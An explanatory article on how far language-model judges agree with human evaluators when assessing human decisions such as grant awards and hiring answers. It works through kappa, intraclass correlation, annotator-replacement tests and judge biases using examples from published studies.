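# Language models as judges of human decisions, and how far they match human labels

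## What it means for a language model to judge a human decision

"LLM-as-a-judge" means asking a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to assess a piece of work against written criteria. Developers first used it to grade the output of other AI systems. Organisations increasingly use it to assess people's work as well, including hiring choices, grant proposals, applications and past decisions that need review. The judge is the model together with its prompt, meaning all the instructions and material it receives. The evaluator is the person or panel whose standards the judge should reproduce. Researchers test whether it does by having both assess the same items and comparing the results.

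### From a file to a verdict

Suppose a foundation gives small research grants. Its grant officers decide which applications to fund, and a senior reviewer keeps a file of 100 of their past decisions. Each entry contains the application, the budget, comments from two referees, and the officer's decision with a line or two of reasons. In one entry, the officer awarded £40,000 to a two-year field study, although a referee doubted that the applicants could recruit enough participants. The officer wrote, "Strong team, worth the risk."

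The reviewer works from a rubric, a written set of criteria and score levels. It requires that the officer dealt with every serious objection, that the cost fits the work, and that the project fits the foundation's aims. The reviewer labels the decision unsound because the file contains no answer to the referee's doubt. A language model with the same rubric labels it sound, citing the team's record. The reviewer's verdict is a human label, and here the reviewer is also the evaluator.

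Getting a verdict from a model takes several steps, each involving a choice. Someone decides what to include from the entry, turns it into text, and writes a prompt containing the rubric, the entry and the permitted answers. The model writes a reply, and a program extracts the label from it. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 human-labelled language datasets, none of them about decisions. Where possible, they gave the models the same instructions that the human labellers had received, and also told them to pick one of the listed answers without explaining it.

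That last step can fail. Some models in the study refused sensitive items, and on medical questions many gave explanations instead of labels. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid reply with a random label, which keeps the number of items equal across models but adds noise. An organisation would do better to send such cases to a person and report how many there were.

Finally, researchers compare the model's verdict with the human label. If several people labelled the same decision, researchers often combine their labels into one reference label, by majority vote or averaging, and score the model against it.

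The foundation could also show the model two decisions at once and ask which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares this method with separate scoring for chatbot answers. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences that separate scores may miss, and its results should change less when the judging model changes. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 100 decisions make 4,950 pairs. The verdict can also depend on which item is shown first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4, then the strongest model, gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time.

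A more basic objection to reviewing decisions in pairs is that the better one may still be bad. A foundation that wants to know which grants it should not have made, for example, needs a verdict on each grant. The practitioner review *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* makes the same point about checking faithfulness, since a text is either faithful to its source or not.

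### What the evaluator would say, what was sound, and what worked

Suppose the field study recruited plenty of participants after all and produced a useful result, but the reviewer still calls the decision unsound. Another experienced reviewer might say that backing a strong team at those odds was reasonable, whatever happened next. The foundation might want a judge to answer any of three different questions: what this reviewer would say, whether the decision was sound given what the officer knew, and how it turned out. A judge can be good at answering one of these and poor at answering the others.

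Researchers have long distinguished how sound a decision was from how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) sort information by whether the decision-maker, the person who later assesses the decision, or both have it. Normally, only the later assessor knows the outcome. The decision-maker could not have used it, so it has no direct bearing on how good the decision was. It can have an indirect bearing, because when the assessor has only a sparse record of the case, a bad outcome is some evidence that the decision-maker had warning signs the assessor cannot see.

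Baron and Hershey tested whether people let outcomes count even when no such inference is available. They gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions that included the relevant probabilities. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

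Twenty students is a small sample, and each of them saw both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people who each saw one version. The effect was larger, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. It also appeared among participants who said that outcomes should not count (0.64, with a wide margin of error). In both experiments people judged invented human decisions, and neither involved a language model, but the labels used to test a model can carry the same bias. A reviewer who goes through old grants usually knows which projects failed, and will probably mark some decisions down for bad luck. A model that matches those labels perfectly reproduces that bias.

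A model's verdict can also conflict with measured results. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a model judge compared AI systems that recommended a sequence of interventions, and it gave the top rank to the system with the worst measured outcomes. That system recommended too much, and its advice was long and confident, which model judges tend to reward. The study tested AI advice on one task, with one family of judges and an outcome measure that the researchers defined themselves. It shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often it happens with human decisions.

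The right comparison for the foundation's judge depends on which of the three the foundation cares about. To predict the reviewer, it needs the reviewer's own labels. To assess soundness, it needs labels from qualified people who saw what the officer saw and did not know the result. For outcomes, it needs to follow up the projects it funded and, where it can, those it turned down.

### Agreement on 100 decisions

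Say the foundation settles on predicting the reviewer. Both the reviewer and the judge label all 100 decisions, with these results:

| | Judge: sound | Judge: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: sound** | 86 | 4 | 90 |
| **Human: unsound** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same label. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) presents it as a standard way to check a judge against people. In this example, raw agreement is (86 + 2) / 100, or 88%, which seems good.

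Most of that 88% would have appeared anyway. The reviewer calls 90% of the decisions sound and the judge calls 94% of them sound. Two raters who handed out labels at those rates without reading anything would both say "sound" on 0.90 × 0.94 = 84.6% of the decisions, and both say "unsound" on 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.6%. Chance agreement is therefore 85.2%. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two raters have filled:

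kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the foundation, kappa is (0.88 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than the label totals alone would produce, and a negative value means less. Cohen suggested treating values from 0.01 to 0.20 as "none to slight" agreement.

The detection rate, called recall or sensitivity in other fields, is the share of decisions people labelled unsound that the judge also marks unsound. The reviewer found ten unsound decisions, and the judge flagged two of them. It also flagged four decisions that the reviewer thought were sound, so two thirds of its flags were false alarms by the reviewer's standard.

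If a rule that called every decision sound without reading the file replaced the judge, raw agreement would rise to 90%. Anyone choosing between the two on raw agreement would therefore pick the rule. But chance agreement would also be 90%, so kappa would be zero, and the detection rate would be zero as well.

The kappa for a given level of agreement depends on how common each label is. If the reviewer and the judge had each called half the decisions unsound, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Organisations that review their own past decisions will probably be closer to the lopsided case, where one label is much more common, because most decisions by competent staff are presumably acceptable.

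Language models that judge AI output have shown the same weakness at catching bad items. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators* describes a test in which GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, checked whether machine-written summaries were consistent with their source articles. GPT-3.5 passed more than 95% of the consistent summaries but caught only 30% to 60% of the inconsistent ones. The model is long out of date, but readers still couldn't see a gap like this from a single figure for overall agreement.

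In a 2012 guide for health researchers, McHugh points out that kappa's estimate of chance agreement assumes that raters guess on every item, at rates that match their totals, and independently of each other. Trained raters don't do this, so the correction for chance may be too large. When one label is very rare, kappa can also be very low even though raters almost always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight people rated extracts from medical records. On one checklist item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.027 (in Fleiss' version, for more than two raters). On five other items, the researchers could not calculate kappa because everyone gave the same answer every time.

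McHugh advises reporting both percent agreement and kappa. She is stricter than Cohen, and treats any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate. With only 100 decisions, her formula for the margin of error gives the foundation's kappa of 0.19 a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.62, so the judge's agreement could be worse than chance or respectable. For a two-way verdict, it is safest to publish the four-cell table itself, because readers can calculate every other figure from it.

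### Scores on a scale

Many rubrics use a score instead of a yes or no. In basic kappa, a disagreement between 7 and 8 counts as much as one between 1 and 10, so researchers use other measures.

Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of items. The common version, Spearman's, replaces each score with its rank and then correlates the ranks, giving 1 for identical order and −1 for reversed order. Suppose the evaluator scores five applications 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the judge scores them 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The rank correlation is 1, although the judge scores every application two points lower. If the pass mark is 6, the evaluator passes four applications and the judge passes two.

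These raters differ in severity, which is how strict a rater is overall, apart from how it ranks items. Rank correlation cannot reveal a fixed difference like this one, but once somebody notices it, they can easily correct it by adding two points to each of the stricter rater's scores.

The intraclass correlation can account for a constant gap between raters. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, describe reliability as the variation in scores that reflects true differences between the items, divided by all the variation, including error. The coefficient has ten forms, and the choice that matters most here is between "consistency", which ignores a constant gap between raters, and "absolute agreement", which counts it as error. In the example, the variance between applications is 2.5, the variance between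 the two raters' average scores is 2, and there is no other variance. Consistency is therefore 2.5 / 2.5 = 1, while absolute agreement is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2) = 0.56, which Koo and Li would call moderate.

Calculating both the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the intraclass correlation is a simple test for differences in severity. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency figure above the absolute-agreement figure indicates a systematic difference between raters. However, if all the applications are of similar quality, the coefficient will be low even when the raters barely differ, because there is little true variation to detect.

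High correlation with human scores is a fairly easy standard to meet. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models as judges of AI-written answers, and 36 of them reached a correlation of 0.80 or more with human scores. The researchers did not accept that as proof of human-like judging, so they added a second stage that compared each model's kappa with the kappa between human annotators, which averaged 0.80. Correlation and kappa values are also not directly comparable. In the study by Bavaresco and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged a rank correlation of 0.50 on graded labels and a kappa of 0.28 on categories, but this does not mean it was nearly twice as good at grading.

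### Reliability and validity

Reliability, in the general sense, is how far repeated or parallel scorings give the same result. The foundation can test its judge by running the same 100 entries again. It should probably test the reviewer too. McHugh cites a study of people re-reading bone X-rays in which individual readers' agreement with themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

Validity is how far a score measures what it is used to measure. A judge must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable judge can still repeat the same mistake every time it is run. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on AI-written answers. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was almost perfectly repeatable, at 0.992 out of 1. Yet it favoured answers because of their position on the page, with a split between the two positions that was 19 percentage points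 away from even.

A judge that agrees with the evaluator is not necessarily valid either. If the foundation uses its judge to decide which officers need retraining, the judge has to measure how sound their decisions are. A high kappa with a reviewer who marks officers down for bad luck would be evidence that the judge measures something else.

### From chatbot answers to human decisions

The method spread from the evaluation of chatbots. By 2023 developers had many chatbots and no quick way to tell which gave better answers to open-ended questions. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, collected answers from six models, and asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Later tests of whether a model may replace human annotators also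 rely on comparing the model with humans and humans with each other.

The 85% agreement figure excludes ties. With ties included, agreement falls to 66%, compared with 63% between people. Easy pairs also raise the average, since agreement was about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality and nearly 100% when one was much better.

Norman and colleagues tested newer judges on the same questions and found raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but 85% agreement with a chance level of one in three would give a kappa of 0.78. More likely, their percentages exclude ties while their kappas include them. The 66% agreement from 2023, which includes ties, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, close to what they found. Their other results give a stronger reason not to generalise, because Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21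 judges on these questions and close to last on a test with objectively correct answers.

A judge's standing can change that much between two sets of AI-written answers, so it may not carry over to human decisions. The results from Bavaresco and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, because the models they tested agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. But on graded labels the models matched non-experts better than experts, and an organisation's evaluators are usually its experts. The models date from 2024, and the texts were items such as sentences and dialogues.

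A language model judging a chatbot's answer can read the whole answer, but one judging a human decision from a file sees only what somebody wrote down. People who label decisions from files already face this problem. In *Categorisation of lumbar spine MRI referrals in Denmark as compliant or non-compliant*, five raters classed 50 referrals for back scans as appropriate or inappropriate under international guidelines. They saw only the tentative diagnosis, the date and the text of the referral. A clinician who had a good reason for the scan but did not write it down would look the same to them as one who had no reason.

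The foundation's field study has this problem. "Strong team, worth the risk" might be all the thought the officer gave to the referee's doubt. Or the officer might have phoned the applicants, heard a convincing recruitment plan and not recorded the call. A reviewer who knows about the call and a judge that has only the file can apply the same standard and still disagree. Restricting both to the file, as the Danish study did with its raters, makes their labels comparable. But they are then labelling the record of the decision, which may be much worse than the decision itself if the officer was busy.

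## The case for letting the model replace human evaluators

Suppose the foundation's senior reviewer cannot keep up with the work, and the foundation has to choose between a second reviewer and a language model. The two reviewers would sometimes disagree. If competent reviewers typically reach a kappa of 0.5 with each other, the foundation accepts that much disagreement by hiring a second one. On this view, it would lose nothing by using a model that also reaches 0.5 with the senior reviewer, and it would spend much less money.

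The model only has to judge as well as the person who would otherwise do the work, and the argument doesn't assume that either is right. That person may not set a very high standard. In the X-ray study that McHugh cites, the readers did not agree reliably even with themselves. People also tire, and how strictly they score can shift over a long batch. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, give both problems and the expense of training scorers as reasons to try a model, although they cite earlier research on these problems and did not measure them.

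Using a model instead of human evaluators saves a lot of money. The most expensive models in the study cost $15 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output in late 2025. At that price, ten verdicts on each of the foundation's 100 decisions, at 400 tokens per verdict, would cost $6, plus the charge for the text the model reads. A foundation that can afford to check one decision in ten by hand could use a model to check all of them.

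The case for replacing human evaluators depends on the claim that the model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Researchers test this claim in several ways, and some tests are much easier to pass than others.

### Scoring answers about hiring teachers

Rubin and Grissom's study comes closer to human decisions than most. They asked aspiring school principals in Tennessee to choose between two candidates for a teaching job. One had an exceptional record of raising students' achievement, but parents had complained that the teacher was too strict. The other was popular with parents and students but had a weaker record. They collected 188 written answers, averaging 49 words. They also interviewed 124 of the aspiring principals about how they would find an effective teacher for every vacancy, and those answers averaged 253 words.

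Several people scored the answers with a rubric. For written answers, the rubric covered how convincing the reasoning was (1 to 5), which candidate the writer preferred and how strongly, and which of six priorities the answer showed, such as academic achievement or fit with the school's culture. The interview question offered no candidates to choose between, so its rubric left out preference. It kept the six priorities and split reasoning into four criteria, such as how actively the person recruited and what evidence they used.

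Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon then scored the same answers, each using three kinds of prompt: the rubric alone, the rubric with scored examples, and the rubric with examples and a step-by-step explanation of each score. Rubin and Grissom used a quarter of the answers to develop the prompts and kept 141 written and 93 interview answers for the test. They ran each model ten times on every answer and used the average score, because trial runs showed that the average stabilized after about ten runs.

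They measured agreement with the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation, which counts a difference in severity as disagreement. These are the results with the most detailed prompt:

| | Written: reasoning | Written: preferred candidate | Written: priorities | Interview: reasoning | Interview: priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
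| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| **Amazon Nova Lite** | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| **Human scorers with each other** | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

All six models beat the human figure for identifying the preferred candidate, and five beat it for identifying the priorities in the written answers. But identifying which candidate someone prefers mostly takes reading comprehension. How convincing the written reasoning was is the criterion closest to judging whether a decision was sound, and no model reached the human figure of 0.79 on it with any prompt.

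Part of that shortfall arises because the models scored more leniently than the humans, which an organisation could correct. The human scorers gave the written reasoning an average of 2.88 out of 5, while the models' averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.38.

The models were weak at scoring reasoning only in the written answers. In the interviews, all six models in the table agreed with the human scorers more on reasoning than on priorities. The wording of the rubric probably explains much of this difference. For written answers, scorers rated "how strong and convincing the reasoning is". For interviews, the rubric tied each score to things a scorer could look for. A 4 for recruiting, for example, meant that the person used several strategies and adapted some to local conditions. The human scorers agreed with each other more on the interview reasoning too.

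More detailed prompts also raised the coefficient for the written answers, by 0.07 on average with scored examples and by 0.10 with explained examples, with the largest gains for the weaker models.

Rubin and Grissom tested whether a model could reproduce the usual human scoring, and they conclude that it apparently can. They also checked for differences by race and sex, and estimated how many human scores such a comparison needs. They say they did not test validity, and the study has no data on whether the people with high scores go on to hire better teachers.

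### A test for replacing one annotator

Rubin and Grissom set two coefficients side by side and left readers to compare them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and they suggest 50 to 100 items. Suppose the foundation gets three reviewers, A, B and C, to label the same 50 decisions, and then runs the model on them too. The test goes like this:

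1. Set A's labels aside. For each decision, work out what share of the remaining reviewers, B and C, gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as A. (For scores on a scale, use the distance from B's and C's scores.)
2. Give the decision +1 if A matches B and C better than the model does, −1 if the model matches them better, and 0 for a tie. The average over all the decisions is A's advantage, d.
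3. Choose an allowance, ε (epsilon), for how much worse than a person the model may be, given that it is cheaper.
4. Test whether A's advantage is significantly smaller than the allowance, using t = (d − ε) / (s / √n), where s is the standard deviation of the values from step 2 and n is the number of decisions.
5. Do the same for B and for C, and correct for having run three tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

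Say A matches B and C better on 7 decisions, the model matches them better on 6, and the other 37 are ties. A's advantage is 1/50, or 0.02, and the standard deviation is about 0.5. With an allowance of 0.15:

t = (0.02 − 0.15) / (0.5 / √50) = −1.84

With 50 decisions, a t value below about −1.68 is significant at the usual 5% level. The model therefore wins against A, even though A did slightly better. Without the allowance, t would be +0.28 and the model would not win.

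This example leaves out the correction for running several tests. If B and C gave the same result as A, the correction would require a p-value below about 0.027. The model would fail, because a t of −1.84 gives a p-value of 0.036. With 60 decisions and the same averages, it would pass.

An organisation may reasonably give up a little quality to save a lot of money, but an allowance means that a model can pass the test and still be worse than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 when the human labels come from crowd workers (people paid by the task online), 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. At 0.2, and with enough decisions, a model can pass even if the expert leads it by almost 20 percentage points. Setting the largest allowance for experts is odd, because organisations tend to use them where mistakes are expensive.

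The basic version also has a serious problem when most decisions get the same label. Suppose the three reviewers label 100 decisions and agree on every one, marking ten as unsound. A rule that calls everything sound ties with each reviewer on 90 decisions and loses on ten, so each reviewer's advantage is 0.10 and the standard deviation is about 0.30. With the allowance for experts, t is −3.3. The rule comfortably beats all three reviewers, even after the correction, although it finds none of the unsound decisions. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified test for unbalanced labels, and an organisation that reviews its own past decisions would almost certainly need it.

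They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. The models did well on human-written text. With no examples in the prompt, at least five of the six passed at labelling articles about climate and at identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews. Experts had labelled three of the datasets, all of AI-written text, and no model passed on two of them. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on one of those two, a set of machine-written summaries. None of the ten datasets contained human decisions for the models to judge.

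Many organisations, like the foundation, have one person whose standards count. In that case, Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing the model with other staff to see which comes closer to that person's judgments. The result depends heavily on who the other staff are, because a model will look good next to people who don't know the work.

### When nobody has labelled everything

Reviewers in a busy organisation usually work through different piles, so no three of them will have labelled the same 50 decisions. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version of the test that doesn't require the same people to label every item. Each item still needs at least three human labels, but different people can label different items.

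A program draws a random sample of items, with repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It makes a second copy of the sample in which the model's label replaces one of the three, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both copies. Like kappa, alpha measures agreement and corrects for chance, and it can handle several raters. The program repeats this process a few hundred times, and the researchers see how much agreement changes when the model takes a person's place.

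The allowance in this test is a tenth of the human disagreement. If people agree at 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04. With the model on the panel, agreement must then stay above 0.56 in at least 95% of the rounds. Only two of the panel's three pairs include the model, so a model that agreed with each person at a little over 0.54 could pass, given enough items.

The rule that labels everything sound no longer passes, because alpha corrects for chance. When the three reviewers agree perfectly, alpha is 1 and the allowance is zero. Replacing one reviewer with the rule lowers alpha to 0.47.

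Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the simulated models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On photographs with known labels, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

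They then ran 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 35%. With each model's best prompt, this rises to 95, or 47%, but that figure is somewhat generous because it is based on the best of up to five attempts on the same data. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement went up when the model replaced a person, which is the best evidence here that a model can improve on another human annotator.

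Results varied more between tasks than between prompts. Every model passed the restaurant review task, but no model passed on any of four other datasets. On one of those four, about loneliness, people agreed with each other at 0.90, but no model kept the panel's agreement above 0.61. So an organisation can't assume that a model will do a task well just because people readily agree on the answers.

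The dataset closest to human decisions is Scruples, in which people make ethical judgements about real-life anecdotes. Human agreement there was 0.38. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the panel raised it to 0.45, while adding Qwen3 14B, a small open model, lowered it to 0.10. Members of the public judging private behaviour are quite different from trained reviewers judging grants, but the best current models' judgements were at least in line with those of the people on the panel.

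The allowance grows as people disagree more, and when human agreement falls below 0.1, even a model that labels at random can pass the test. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when agreement is under 0.2. They also point out that it cannot detect errors the model and the people share, such as marking grants down for bad luck.

### Why an average makes the model look good

The main objection to the case for replacement is that Rubin and Grissom compared each model with the average of the human scorers, while their figure for human agreement compares one scorer with another. Individual quirks partly cancel out in an average, so anyone who scores roughly as people do will agree with the average more than with an individual.

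Suppose that any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.5. If each reviewer's scores have a variance of 1, then half of it comes from judgement that the reviewers share and half from individual noise. Averaging five reviewers keeps the shared half and cuts the noise to a fifth, so the average has a variance of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A sixth reviewer of the same quality has a covariance of 0.5 with that average, which gives a correlation of:

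0.5 / √(1 × 0.6) = 0.65

The sixth reviewer is no better than the other five, even though a correlation of 0.65 with their average looks much better than the 0.5 between individual reviewers. A model that correlates with the average at 0.60 is slightly worse than another person would be, though it seems better when compared with 0.5. Its correlation with individual reviewers would be only about 0.46.

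The same reasoning, adapted to the intraclass correlation, changes some of Rubin and Grissom's comparisons between models and people. They do not report how many people scored each answer. If three people did, and their errors were independent, an additional human scorer would reach about 0.66 against their average on the priorities in the written answers, compared with the published human figure of 0.56. Five of the six models in the table beat 0.56, but only Claude Sonnet 4 beats 0.66. GPT-5 narrowly beats the published human figure on interview reasoning, 0.87 to 0.86, but would narrowly trail an additional person, who would reach about 0.90. Every model except Nova Lite would still lead on the preferred candidate.

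*Judge's Verdict* has the same weakness in its first stage. To pass, a model's scores had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three people's scores for each AI-written answer. The three annotators agreed with each other at about 0.79. By the arithmetic above, a fourth annotator would correlate with their average at about 0.85, so the pass mark was lower than the human standard it was meant to represent. Of the 54 models, 36 passed, but only 13 reached 0.85.

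The second stage, which compares kappas, is fairer, because it takes a model's kappa with each annotator separately and then averages the three. A z-score shows how far the result is from the human average:

z = (model's average kappa − average kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

*Judge's Verdict* calls a model "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1 (23 models) and "super-consistent" if its z is above 1 (four models). The researchers leave open whether a super-consistent model is more reliable than a person or has missed subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. We would expect some super-consistency from any judge that is less noisy than a person. For example, if people correlate at 0.5 with each other, a judge that tracked their shared judgement perfectly would correlate with each of them at 0.71.

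The z-scores may be unreliable because the standard deviation in the formula comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three annotators. The published scores also don't follow from the formula and the stated human average of 0.801. GPT-4.1's kappa of 0.792 is below that average, but its z-score is +0.41. The scores seem to centre on a kappa of about 0.78. If they centred on 0.801, noticeably fewer than 27 models would pass.

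A fair comparison measures the model and the person against the same target. One way is to leave out each person in turn and compare both that person and the model with everyone who remains, as Calderon and colleagues do. Another is to compare single raters with single raters throughout, as in the second stage of Judge's Verdict. An organisation that has already calculated a correlation with an average can use the formula above to work out what a further human would have scored. It can average the model's scores over ten runs before making the comparison, as long as it will also do so in practice.

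### Replacing one evaluator or all of them

Even when the comparison is fair, a pass only supports replacing one person, because both tests replace a single human evaluator with the model and keep the others. Many organisations use panels because individual judgements are noisy, and they may be tempted to replace the whole panel once the model has passed.

If reviewers' scores correlate with each other at 0.5, a single reviewer's scores correlate at 0.71 with the reviewers' shared judgement, and the average of five reviewers' scores correlates with it at 0.91. If a foundation replaced a panel of five with a model as good as one reviewer, that correlation would fall from 0.91 to 0.71, even though the model had met the standard of agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other.

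Averaging five runs of the model would not replace the panel, because it removes random differences between runs but keeps any tendency they share, such as the leniency of the models in Rubin and Grissom's study. The case for replacement is therefore strongest where one person now does the work, as the foundation's senior reviewer does, or where nobody does it because it costs too much.

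## The case that agreement with labels is not enough

A model can pass all of these tests without measuring what the foundation cares about. Suppose grant officers write long notes when they have thought a decision through and short ones when they are in a hurry. A judge that passed every decision with long notes would often agree with the senior reviewer. Its agreement rate would look the same as that of a judge that weighed the reasons, until officers noticed that long notes pass and started padding them.

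People who hold this view treat a judge as a measuring instrument, so they want evidence that it responds to the intended quality and not to something that often accompanies it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) bases the argument on measurement theory from the social sciences. It argues that developers adopted judges of AI-written text before anyone had properly examined their reliability and validity.

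Some language models do no better at matching human labels than a rule that doesn't use the text being judged. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges on answers to questions from a Reddit forum, some written by Reddit users and some by ChatGPT. A rule based only on whether a Reddit user or ChatGPT wrote the answer matched the human labels 68.1% of the time. Three language models that were given the answers scored between 65.0% and 71.6%, and none was significantly better or worse than the rule. On a set of chatbot replies, a rule that didn't use the reply was right 60% of the time, while the same three models were right 39% to 55% of the time.

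The models may not have used a shortcut, but 70% agreement on labels like these is no evidence that a judge has read anything. An organisation can check its own labels in the same way, by testing how well the length of the notes or the name of the officer predicts the reviewer's verdicts.

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) propose another check, designed for benchmarks of AI output. They measure how much of a judge's overall verdict its rubric can explain. If a judge scores an application well on every criterion and then rejects it, something outside the rubric probably affected the verdict.

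### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues had 21 models from nine companies judge AI-written answers, and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks (standard test sets) whose labels mean different things. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built from their chatbot questions, records which of two answers people preferred. JudgeBench records which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench labels one answer in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected.

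On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa, agreed with people 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues blame chance agreement, but for Gemini's two figures to fit together, chance agreement would have to be 69%:

(0.849 − 0.691) / (1 − 0.691) = 0.511

Chance agreement gets that high only when both raters give one particular label to about four items in five, but Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced.

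The discrepancy comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. The kappa figure must include them, because 84.9% agreement on two balanced labels would give a kappa of about 0.70. Including ties lowers kappa for a judge that rarely calls one, and models may call very few. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25% of comparisons between chatbot answers.

If people called 15.5% of the MT-Bench comparisons ties and Gemini called none, Gemini's agreement with people across all the comparisons would be 71.7%, chance agreement would be about 42%, and kappa would be 0.51, which matches the published value. On that assumption, ties account for 13 points of the 34-point gap between Gemini's agreement and its kappa, and the correction for chance accounts for 21. In the 2023 results from Zheng and colleagues, ties and the correction each account for about half of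 GPT-4's gap. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap is only about 10 points, and the published kappas are close to what the formula gives.

Norman and colleagues are right to recommend kappa as the main figure, but much of the gap they report comes from comparing two different sets of items. An organisation would create the same gap by letting reviewers mark decisions as "borderline" and counting agreement only on the rest.

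Their comparison between benchmarks is better evidence for this view. GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, have almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench GPT-4o scores 0.309 and GPT-5.4 0.606. Anyone who had tested the two only against people's preferences would have seen no reason to switch to the newer one. The foundation would run the same risk if it validated a judge against the reviewer's verdicts and then used it to find unsound decisions.

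The judges' rankings also changed a lot between benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from third on MT-Bench to 13th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. The order on MT-Bench is partly noise, because neighbouring judges' kappas are less than 0.01 apart on average and each has a margin of error of roughly 0.03. But kappas on JudgeBench run from 0.27 to 0.88, too wide a range for noise to explain.

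Giving the same verdict on every run is even weaker evidence of a good judge than agreeing with labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost perfectly repeatable on MT-Bench, at 0.988 out of 1, yet it chose the answer in one position about 62.5% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Swapping the order changed its verdict on 12% of MT-Bench pairs and 22% of JudgeBench pairs. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge, changed its verdict on 37% of JudgeBench pairs when the order was swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable but had almost no position bias.

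Repeatability also depends on temperature, a setting that the organisation controls. Norman and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, where a model almost always picks its most likely next word. In earlier studies that they cite, judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that judges' scores for AI-written text varied between runs and were almost arbitrary in the worst case.

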